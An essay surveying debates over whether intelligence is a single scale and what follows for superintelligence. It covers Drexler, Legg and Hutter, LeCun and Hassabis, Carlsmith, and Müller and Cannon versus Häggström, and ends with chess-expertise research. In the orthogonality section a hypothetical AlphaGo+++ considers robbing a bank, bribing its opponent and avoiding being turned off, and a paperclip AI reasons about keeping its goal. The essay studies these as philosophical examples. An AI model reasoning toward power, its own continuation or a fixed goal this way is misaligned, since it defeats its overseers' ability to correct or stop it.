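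Commenters on an older LessWrong essay, *The Futility of Intelligence*, worked through a version of this problem in which a general wins four seemingly even battles in a row and concludes that he is a genius. A general no better than his opponents would do the same one time in sixteen. One commenter estimated that, if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, there was about a 93 per cent chance that the general was skilled.

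Another objected that this ignores how he came to our attention. Investment companies start many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the results of the rest. Suppose there are 1,600 generals, of whom 16 are geniuses who always win and the rest have an even chance of winning each battle. All 16 geniuses will win four in a row, and so will about 99 of the others. A general known only to have won four in a row therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of being a genius.

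Selection is a weaker objection when someone can repeat a feat on demand. If a player keeps naming countries correctly in unedited live rounds, luck soon stops being a plausible explanation. The origin of the skill and how common it is remain uncertain.

### Replacing "intelligence" with "magic"

*The Futility of Intelligence* itself makes the broader complaint that people treat "intelligence" as an explanation when they have only named the thing that needs explaining. Its pseudonymous author, XiXiDu, suggests deleting the word. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world" becomes "the AI will invent nanotechnology and take over the world", and the reader knows as much as before. XiXiDu also suggests replacing "intelligence" with "magic". If someone says that superhuman magic will use the internet to get hold of physical machinery, the reader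 learns as much about how this would happen as when the word was "intelligence".

A commenter called Yvain defended the word "intelligent" by comparing it with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, since it might instead have had a head start or the others might not have been trying. Likewise, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent denies that he won through luck, larger numbers or better weapons. Such an explanation can be useful without describing muscles or brain cells.

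"Intelligence" explains something when there is evidence against rival explanations. By this standard, it doesn't yet explain Guzmán's success, because nobody has ruled out money and connections. A chess champion who beats opponents with the same training is a better case, though calling him intelligent doesn't establish whether his ability extends beyond chess.

The deletion exercise also has a weakness, which another commenter pointed out. It works on the nanotechnology sentence because that sentence already says what the AI will do. But if the claim is that an AI will use its intelligence to take over by some means we can't foresee, deleting "intelligence" removes part of the meaning. An AI could do countless unforeseeable things, and very few of them would let it take over. Finding those few takes some ability, and we need a name for it. Yudkowsky's argument about strict magic involves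 a similar situation, in which the observer expects success without knowing the method.

In a follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, XiXiDu conceded that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power but maintained that it is too vague for estimating how likely an AI is to have an advantage over us, or how large the advantage would be. The follow-up compares it to the word "tech" in draft scripts for Star Trek. According to the former writer Ron Moore, the writers would have a character "tech the tech" to get out of trouble, and consultants filled in the scientific terms later. One reader thought the comparison unfair, arguing that if you ask where your keys are and someone answers that they exist, the answer is useless but not meaningless, since you would want to know if they had been destroyed.

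These replies don't refute XiXiDu's narrower claim. We can bet sensibly on the cheetah because people have timed cheetahs, but we have no comparable measurements of a superintelligence. From "it will win because it is more intelligent", we therefore learn what sort of advantage to look for, but not how big it is.

Yvain's best argument for expecting large benefits from greater general intelligence starts with a comparison to animals and young children. Dogs, chimpanzees and five-year-olds would make terrible generals, mathematicians, politicians and chefs, however much training they had. Humans did not evolve a separate capacity for chess or submarine warfare, so Yvain credits their success at both to general intelligence, and sees no reason why more of it should stop helping above the level of an ordinary person.

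Yvain's argument is also the best available answer to Wyeth's point about experience, because it shows that practice helps only a mind that can already make use of it. But the argument compares species, so it explains why people can learn chess and dogs can't. It doesn't explain why Carlsen plays better than the millions of other people who have learned it. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to expect a lot from a superintelligence, but that reason doesn't depend on Carlsen's skill.

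### Many narrow systems

Zack M. Davis drew a different lesson from the exchange under Expertium's post. He suggested that deep learning, the training method behind most modern AI, may be a new source of superhuman abilities on various narrow problems. That would have large consequences for the world even if nobody ever built an AGI. Wyeth's chess engine would then be a small example of what to expect, and similar machines would do more important tasks than playing chess.

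Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already developed a similar theory in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's examples include translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, computer hacking and military strategy. He expects developers to build substantially separate systems for these tasks, with broader services calling on narrower ones.

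Drexler's model for this is the modern company, which can do things no individual can because it employs people who know different things. An organic chemist and a financial manager can train at the same time, since neither needs much of what the other is learning, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Something similar can happen inside a single AI system. He describes a translation system in which a managing component passed sentence fragments to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The small networks started out alike and came to specialise in different aspects of the text during training, without anyone assigning them roles.

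Drexler's set of AI services includes the service of developing new ones. If no existing system can do a task, development systems design, train and test one that can. AI research also consists of tasks, so machines can gradually take over more of it. The whole collection can then improve quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

Drexler also separates two meanings of "intelligent". We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being good at something. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories would still be a brilliant expert. Learning ability and competence usually go together in humans, but developers can train an AI system and then release a fixed version that learns nothing further. The five feats in Expertium's post show competence, but they aren't automatically evidence of the ability to learn, which a mind like Viliam's superhero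 needs to keep adding new skills.

The future Drexler describes still includes general intelligence. He calls his model "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) and says that the "C" is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. By the definition used here, the collection of services would be generally intelligent even if no single service were. Davis's suggestion is more modest, since a handful of superhuman systems could change the world without taking over most human work.

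Neither picture is especially reassuring. Drexler warns that people could use AI services to do harm or to build the kind of dangerous agent he hopes to avoid, and that services working together might start to behave like such an agent without anyone intending it.

The largest gap in the 2019 account is foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, excuses the omission because the report came out shortly before GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The post credits Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge, unified system, but concludes that his model needs an update. One general model can now support services that Drexler expected to be largely separate, so the engine is a less typical example of AI than it was when he wrote.

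Some researchers still defend specialisation. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler points to systems in which some models direct other, specialised ones, and argues that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues question whether humans are general and call AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. If they are right about where AI is heading, a collection of systems could one day have every skill on Expertium's list even though each system had at most one. Controlling the collection would then depend greatly on whether its systems could check one another, as Drexler proposes, or acted together as a single agent.

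## The case that intelligence is not a single quantity

Cole Wyeth complained that Expertium's post persuades only readers who already accept a certain model of intelligence. This is probably the single-scale model, which ranks all minds on one line from least to most intelligent. On this model, Rainbolt and Carlsen stand a little above the rest of us, and a superintelligence stands far above them and has more of whatever their position gives them. The earlier comparison of mice, chimpanzees and humans by brain size relied on the same model.

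The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue directly against this model, which they call the linear model, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the pace of progress. Someone who draws an exponential curve of machine intelligence over time also accepts the model, because the curve's vertical axis places every mind on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the model in the usual story of AI progress, where narrow AI comes first, AGI arrives at roughly the human level and superintelligence follows. Bostrom, for example, describes a machine that matches a human, then matches all of humanity combined, and then goes far beyond both.

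### What counts as "human-level"

The story depends on there being a human level of intelligence for machines to reach, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel have three complaints about that standard. It shifts, since people treated chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. It is vague, because nobody knows how many strengths make up for how many weaknesses. It is also arguably unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, yet we don't use them as the standard. We measure machines by what humans happen to do well and give less attention to our tiny working memory and slow arithmetic.

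The complaint about shifting is the weakest. People who drop a test after a machine passes it may have learned that it was a bad test, and chess turned out to require much less general ability than many had thought. Vagueness is a more serious problem, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

System A scores 100 on one task and 20 on another. System B scores 60 on both. To say which is more intelligent overall, we have to decide how much each task counts.

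| Weight on first task / second task | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| 70% / 30% | 76 | 60 | A |
| 30% / 70% | 44 | 60 | B |

Further testing won't settle the matter, because we already know all four scores exactly. Even equal weights aren't fully neutral, because the average depends on how each task is marked. If the examiners double all the marks on the second task, A has 100 and 40 and B has 60 and 120, so B leads by 90 to 70 on a simple average. We could also penalize very low scores by multiplying each system's two original scores and taking the square root, which gives A about 45 and B 60. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this problem with any composite score. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they expect that some Model Y will be about as plausible and give a very different result.

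Someone comparing the systems can choose the weights to suit a purpose. A hospital that needs one task done far more often than the other has good reason to prefer A or B. But its ranking measures how useful the systems are to that hospital, and a buyer with different needs could reasonably reverse it.

The weights would also matter less if a single capacity explained performance on all the tasks, since we could try to measure that capacity instead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. They also do not accept IQ as a measure of such a capacity. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern that psychologists call the g factor, but this correlation need not hold in machines. Language models have scored above the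 human average on IQ tests, but those scores do not show that the models can cope with as many real situations as a person can.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to compressing general intelligence into one number, but they don't reject the concept altogether, and their definition of it is close to the one used here. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities and occasionally makes a mistake that hardly any human would make. "Strange" here means unlike us. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and an AI is stranger still, because it doesn't have to find food or a mate as humans and octopuses do.

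Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it a completely wrong label. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs don't really understand what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Humans also make visual errors when they fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that we lack general intelligence.

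Neither a ridiculous error nor an astonishing success on one task shows how capable a system is in general. Wyeth makes the point about success using the chess engine, and it applies equally to a machine that can tell where a photograph of the sky was taken.

They also predict that as long as AI's architecture differs from ours, humans will probably keep some strengths that machines lack, so a mixed profile is much more likely than machine superiority in virtually all intellectual tasks. The difference in architecture gives this prediction only limited support. It is a good reason to expect an uneven profile, but an uneven profile can lie entirely above ours. If people score 100 on each of two tasks and a machine scores 900 and 110, the machine's abilities are very uneven, but it is still better at both. Chess engines work quite differently from human players, yet there is no kind of chess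 in which we reliably beat them. We have to look at machines themselves to find out whether their weakest abilities stay below the human level.

### A formula with the weights written in

One could try to choose the weights by a general principle. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from a verbal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

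Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game of guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
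- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the result, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter weight each environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest description. Equal positive weights would not give a meaningful average because there are infinitely many environments. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

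Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but its fifth term is 58. Legg and Hutter point out that an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong, so the testers evidently regard a preference for simplicity as part of being intelligent. The extra weight on simple environments is meant to make agents who share this preference do better on average.

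Suppose we apply the formula to two environments, where system A scores 1.0 in one and 0.2 in the other, and system B scores 0.6 in both. If one environment takes 3 bits to describe and the other takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. If A is strong in the simpler environment, A gets about 0.131 and B about 0.094. If A is strong in the more complex one, A gets about 0.056 and B still gets 0.094. The ranking changes because the principle gives the simpler task four times as much weight.

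Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess takes many bits to describe, which gives it a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly at everything else. They rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. They note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody can build because its calculations are not computable, scores highest. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank. They suggest that our score may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

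*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. That reasoning does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about which hypothesis to believe, and someone can follow it without thinking that success in a simple world is worth more than success in a complicated one.

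The ranking also depends on which reference computer we choose. Legg and Hutter point out that switching computers can add only a fixed number of bits to a description, and they expect that number to be small for any reasonable computer. But the weights depend exponentially on description length, so a change of 10 bits can alter a weight about a thousandfold, which would easily reverse the order of A and B. The formula therefore shows that we can define a single scale for all agents, but it gives no reason to prefer that scale to another, especially if we care mostly about complicated tasks such as running a laboratory, to which it gives almost no weight.

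### LeCun, Hassabis and chess

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI had the same disagreement in public. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised, so our sense of being general is an illusion. One of his examples was chess, where a good player has to explore a branching tree of possible moves. He said our brains have too little memory to do this well.

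Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it learns from. But he regards both human brains and AI foundation models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and says they could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

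LeCun and Hassabis are measuring different things. LeCun considers the share of all possible tasks that people can do well, which is tiny, while Hassabis considers what people could learn without practical limits, which may be nearly everything. Neither measure helps much in comparing minds. Every finite system fails LeCun's test, and an old laptop with unlimited extra memory would pass a test that required only the ability to compute anything computable. The definition used here falls between the two because it requires breadth under ordinary limits, not success at everything. By that standard, people are quite general.

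### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Both sides mention the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Chollet has also used it against the idea of general intelligence. In its usual form, the theorem concerns methods that search for a good option by trying one after another. All such methods that never repeat a try perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options, with each assignment counted equally.

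For example, suppose there are three closed boxes, and each may or may not contain a prize. That makes eight possible arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, the first box you open has a prize in four of them, whichever box it is. If you find a prize, four arrangements remain, and each of the other boxes has a prize in two of them. Opening the first box therefore tells you nothing about the others, so no order of opening the boxes does better on average than any other.

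Now suppose you know that there are exactly two prizes, always in neighbouring boxes. Only two arrangements are possible, and the middle box has a prize in both. Opening it first always succeeds, while opening an end box first succeeds half the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the arrangements are not all equally likely.

Our world is much more like the second case, which is why Yudkowsky could dismiss the theorem as irrelevant in practice. A method that exploits the world's regularities can do well on very many real tasks while averaging no better than chance across all imaginable ones. So the theorem rules out a mind that beats every rival on average over all imaginable problems, but not one that beats humans at everything humans care about. It also doesn't show that a specialist must beat a generalist at any particular task.

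### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and his co-authors developed his side of the dispute into a proposal that the field stop aiming at AGI (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argues that a definition of the goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that current definitions fail this test. A system that could do anything computable is not feasible. One that matches humans is not truly general, because humans aren't. A long list of jobs gives no clear measure of progress, because the list keeps growing.

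Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They think such systems will succeed by specialising, as DeepMind's AlphaFold did in predicting protein structures. They doubt that one AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will match a specialist at either.

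Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case for specialisation on the no-free-lunch theorem, which they restate in terms of energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This is a separate argument, because the theorem isn't about energy. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, which is not always true. Someone who learns to read, for example, can use the skill in every subject. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. How often each happens in large AI systems is an empirical question.

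The new measure doesn't solve the weighting problem either. Suppose one system learns chemistry in a day and law in a year, and another learns each in a month. To call one the faster learner overall, we would have to decide how much each subject counts. The definition also covers only tasks outside the human range that have "utility", a term the paper deliberately leaves undefined.

They write that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively, and that it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. This undermines the argument from extreme skill, which uses him as an example of how far intelligence can reach. But it also means that the best human at a task may be far below the limit of what is possible, as people who expect superhuman machines have argued.

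SAI would be able to learn to outdo people at anything they do, which sounds a lot like Viliam's superhero, who copies every skill he sees. The main difference is that Goldfeder and colleagues expect many specialised parts, while Viliam imagined one mind. So someone can reject the term "general intelligence" and still expect AI to become extraordinarily capable. LeCun does, however, deny that intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

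### Doing without the scale

People who expect superintelligence have mostly responded that their case doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies their book on the dangers of superintelligence. (A scalar is a quantity that a single number can express.) They agree that capabilities run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, but they deny that these complications will happen to stop AI near the human level. They argue that animal intelligence is not a scalar either, yet humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between machines and humans.

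This is a fair reply to the charge that they assume a scale, but it gives little reason to expect the gap, since one large gap in the past shows only that such gaps are possible.

Scott Alexander argues in the Astral Codex Ten essay on "Platonism" cited earlier that concepts are bundles of useful correlations, so a word can be useful without naming a single quantity. When we say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, we mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things. We use one word because these facts nearly always go together. The word stops helping when they don't. If Tyson would beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing but lose to him at lifting weights, as he might, the question of who is stronger has no objective answer. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but it may be impossible to say whether he was more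 intelligent than Beethoven.

Alexander's account would fail if the correlations between abilities were weak. He says that if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or winning fights, we should give up the word "strength". For intelligence, he relies on the correlations among human abilities, on differences between species, and on newer language models' improvement over older ones at both verbal and mathematical tests.

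He also answers the point about exponential curves with the example of a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still. This "strength explosion" is possible even though strength isn't a single quantity, because the person only has to be strong enough to open this particular lid. Likewise, an AI that designed better computer chips could help to produce a more capable AI, which might design better chips again. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a single scale, but the feedback loop requires only progress at the tasks involved in building AI.

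### Better at every task

The weighting example also suggests a way to define superintelligence without a scale. A third system, C, that scored 110 on the first task and 70 on the second would beat both A and B on each task. It would therefore rank above them whatever the weights, even though we still can't rank A against B. Doubling the marks on one task or changing the formula for combining them wouldn't affect C's position, provided that better scores always produce a better total.

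In a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, treats intelligence as having many dimensions. He defines increasing an agent's intelligence as improving it on at least one dimension without making it worse on any other.

Bostrom's definition is a little looser, since it requires superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest. If there are exceptions, the overall ranking can again depend on how the domains are weighted, but this rarely matters when the lead elsewhere is large. Suppose people score 100 on every task, and a machine scores 200 on most tasks and 50 on a few. The machine has the higher weighted average unless those few tasks carry more than two thirds of the total weight. Someone could insist on such weights, perhaps because they value one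 human ability above everything else, but they would have to defend them.

This answers the objection that superintelligence makes no sense without a single scale of intelligence. People can still disagree about which domains are "of interest", and dividing tasks very finely may reveal a few more in which humans lead. The larger disagreement is whether anything like C will exist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to resemble A, with very high scores in some domains and low scores in others, and a definition can't prove them wrong.

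Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) avoids much of this problem by using "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating. Carlsmith says that "very little will rest on the term". He grants that the cluster has many dimensions but doesn't think this rules out all comparison, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though many things make a house good to live in.

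The systems he worries about have to outperform the best humans only at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. They must also make plans based on models of the world, and understand what they would gain by having more power over people. A system may consist of many smaller ones working together. He says this doesn't require superintelligence or even AGI, so a system could qualify even if it were very bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

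Carlsmith also treats the comparison with chimpanzees more cautiously than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He points out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent, which challenges the claim some people make that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent. A single scale of intelligence doesn't distinguish the two cases, since each involves a more intelligent species and a less intelligent one. The difference in outcome suggests that certain abilities, perhaps including the ability to build on what earlier generations learned, matter far more than a general lead in intelligence.

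A drawback of Carlsmith's approach is that, without the word "intelligence", a system's success at research no longer even appears to be a reason to expect success at persuasion. Each ability on his list needs its own evidence, unless there is evidence that the abilities occur together. Carlsmith also admits that his standard is imprecise, because the tasks that bring power change with society and technology.

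### Two meanings of "intelligence" in arguments about risk

Even an argument that doesn't need a scale of intelligence can go wrong by using the word "intelligence" in two senses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) claim that the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity makes this mistake. As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal.

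Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" has to mean something different in each. AI must have general intelligence like ours, only more of it, to escape our control. This includes the ability to step back from a task and see it in a wider setting, as when an adult lets a child win at chess because the point is to enjoy the game. The claim that any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence holds only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal without questioning the goal. Because the two premises use different meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow.

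They try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a mind that greatly exceeds ours in virtually all domains should be able to do so too. Loss of control becomes doubtful if the word means instrumental intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but poses no threat, because it can't consider anything beyond the board.

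Müller and Cannon then imagine a hugely improved version, AlphaGo+++, that can. It works out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why such a machine would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the machine thoughts about how to win but not about whether other things matter more.

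Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument. The first is that no goal may really be better than another, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. The second is that the machine could see what was right but feel no motivation to do it. They reply that either assumption would need a substantial defence. They also say that they may have missed something, that badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage, and that the risk deserves study because the stakes are so high.

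Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is good enough at finding means to its goal will look beyond the board, because doing so helps it win. It can also think about ethics. But if its only goal is to win at Go, then "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is false by its own standard, since the number of wins stays the same. Greater intelligence should make the machine less likely to accept that statement, just as it should make a mind less likely to accept other falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

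He also explains why a machine would tend to keep its goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and switching would usually mean fewer, so it would keep its goal. But it would switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find and offered a mountain of them in exchange for a change of goal, because switching would then mean more paperclips.

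Häggström allows for one serious exception. Objective moral truths might exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent might be able to discover them, and the discovery might compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he doubts that all three are true, but if they are, most of his reasoning fails. He admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which the exception would contradict. Since he can't rule the exception out, he concludes that it lowers the risk without removing it.

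Häggström has the stronger argument in the main dispute, because Müller and Cannon don't show that searching more widely for means to an end leads to giving up that end. But his argument depends on defining instrumental intelligence broadly enough to cover everything a person can think about. AlphaGo lacks that breadth, and its superhuman skill at Go gives it no way to acquire it. Müller and Cannon's question of how a machine gets from playing Go to reasoning about the rest of the world is therefore still a good one for anyone who argues from a single astonishing skill. The orthogonality thesis has no role in the argument from extreme skill, because a kindly superintelligence could also have magical-seeming abilities.

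### Which versions need a single scale

If Expertium's last line means that we should extrapolate from ordinary people, through Rainbolt and Carlsen, to the machine, the argument depends on the single-scale model, or at least on abilities rising together so closely that one number summarises them well. Otherwise, a machine "more intelligent than Rainbolt" could be better at working out where photographs were taken but no better at talking to bank robbers. A correlation among human abilities would not be enough for this argument, because the correlation would also have to hold for machines.

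Neither Viliam's version, in which one mind has every extreme skill at once, nor Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power needs a scale. The mind Viliam describes would be like system C, at least equal to each specialist at their own speciality and better than everyone at the combination. Both versions still need evidence for the accumulation step, and without a scale that step has to be shown directly.

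The calibration reading uses only the first of the four premises, so it doesn't even need the concept of intelligence.

Magic in the strict sense doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, and a strange intelligence may even be more likely to produce it. A machine could know facts in one field that an observer doesn't, while being worse than the observer in other fields. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we fail to appreciate what it is doing. The classifiers they discuss respond to patterns in a photograph that no human can see, though nobody would call them superintelligent.

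## What explains extreme human skill

Psychologists argued about whether great ability comes from intelligence long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1869 Francis Galton used biographical dictionaries to trace the relatives of eminent people. Among the descendants of the 300 most distinguished men, 36 per cent of sons, 9.5 per cent of grandsons and 1.5 per cent of great-grandsons also became eminent. Galton concluded that eminence comes from "natural ability". John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought more intensive practice was the most reasonable explanation of success, and even of genius. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a dispute that has lasted well over a century.

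Galton's figures cannot separate inherited talent from other family advantages, because a judge's son may also benefit from his father's books and connections. Later researchers had more success by analyzing expert performance in the laboratory and, in one case, by training an ordinary student to become an expert.

### What chess masters remember

Chess suits this research because it has an objective measure of skill. Players gain and lose points on the Elo scale according to their tournament results. Beginners have fewer than 800 points and experts usually have more than 2,000.

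The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players. The masters considered about as many moves, or perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead, but they spent their time on better moves. They were also strikingly better at remembering positions. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, they could set it up again almost perfectly.

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested whether chess masters simply have better memories. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked for five seconds at positions with 24 to 26 pieces from published games. The master then put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. If the master had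 a generally superior memory, he should have stayed ahead on the random positions too.

Their explanation is called chunking. Most people can hold about seven unrelated items in mind for a short time, but an item can be a group of pieces. A master who has seen a castled king behind its pawns thousands of times can store the whole arrangement as one item, or chunk. A random board has hardly any familiar patterns, so he has to remember it piece by piece, as a beginner does.

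Chase and Simon looked for the chunks by timing how players placed the pieces. Players put down a few pieces in quick succession, paused, and put down a few more. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, for instance because one defended the other, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related only slightly more often than expected by chance. The master's first group averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types: chains of pawns, castled kings and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

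Under the chunking theory, the master should have remembered larger chunks than the beginner but no more of them. Instead, he remembered nearly eight chunks, while the beginner remembered five. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into larger structures, or fill in some pieces from his general knowledge of how such positions look.

The classic textbook finding that chess skill doesn't help players recall random boards is slightly wrong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for three to ten seconds. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time. Most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect so small an effect. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about one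 more piece from a random position, compared with about five more from a real one.

Gobet and Simon don't think this small advantage means that masters have better memories. In 1927, three researchers in Moscow gave top masters a battery of psychological tests, and the masters did better than other people only when the material involved chess. Gobet and Simon's explanation is that pieces placed at random sometimes form a familiar pattern, and someone who knows more patterns will notice more of them. A computer program that learned patterns from real games also got better at random boards as it learned more patterns. Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* points out that the advantage counts against theories in which experts remember a position by a high-level label, such as the name of an opening, since a random board has no such label.

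### From seven digits to eighty

These experiments show that a master's memory depends on what he has learned, but not whether only gifted people can learn so much. Studying established masters cannot answer that, because nobody tested them before they took up chess.

In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) paid a beginner, an undergraduate they call SF, to practise remembering digits for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for over two years. SF had average memory and intelligence for a college student. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

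SF could recall about seven digits at first. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that he reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. According to Chase and Ericsson, his eventual span of about 80 was four times the longest previously recorded.

For the first four days SF did no better than a volunteer who later gave up, and on the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his score jumped. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group could not be a time, he used something else, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6 and 1943 became a date near the end of the Second World War. After about 100 sessions he could code 95 per cent of the digits he heard.

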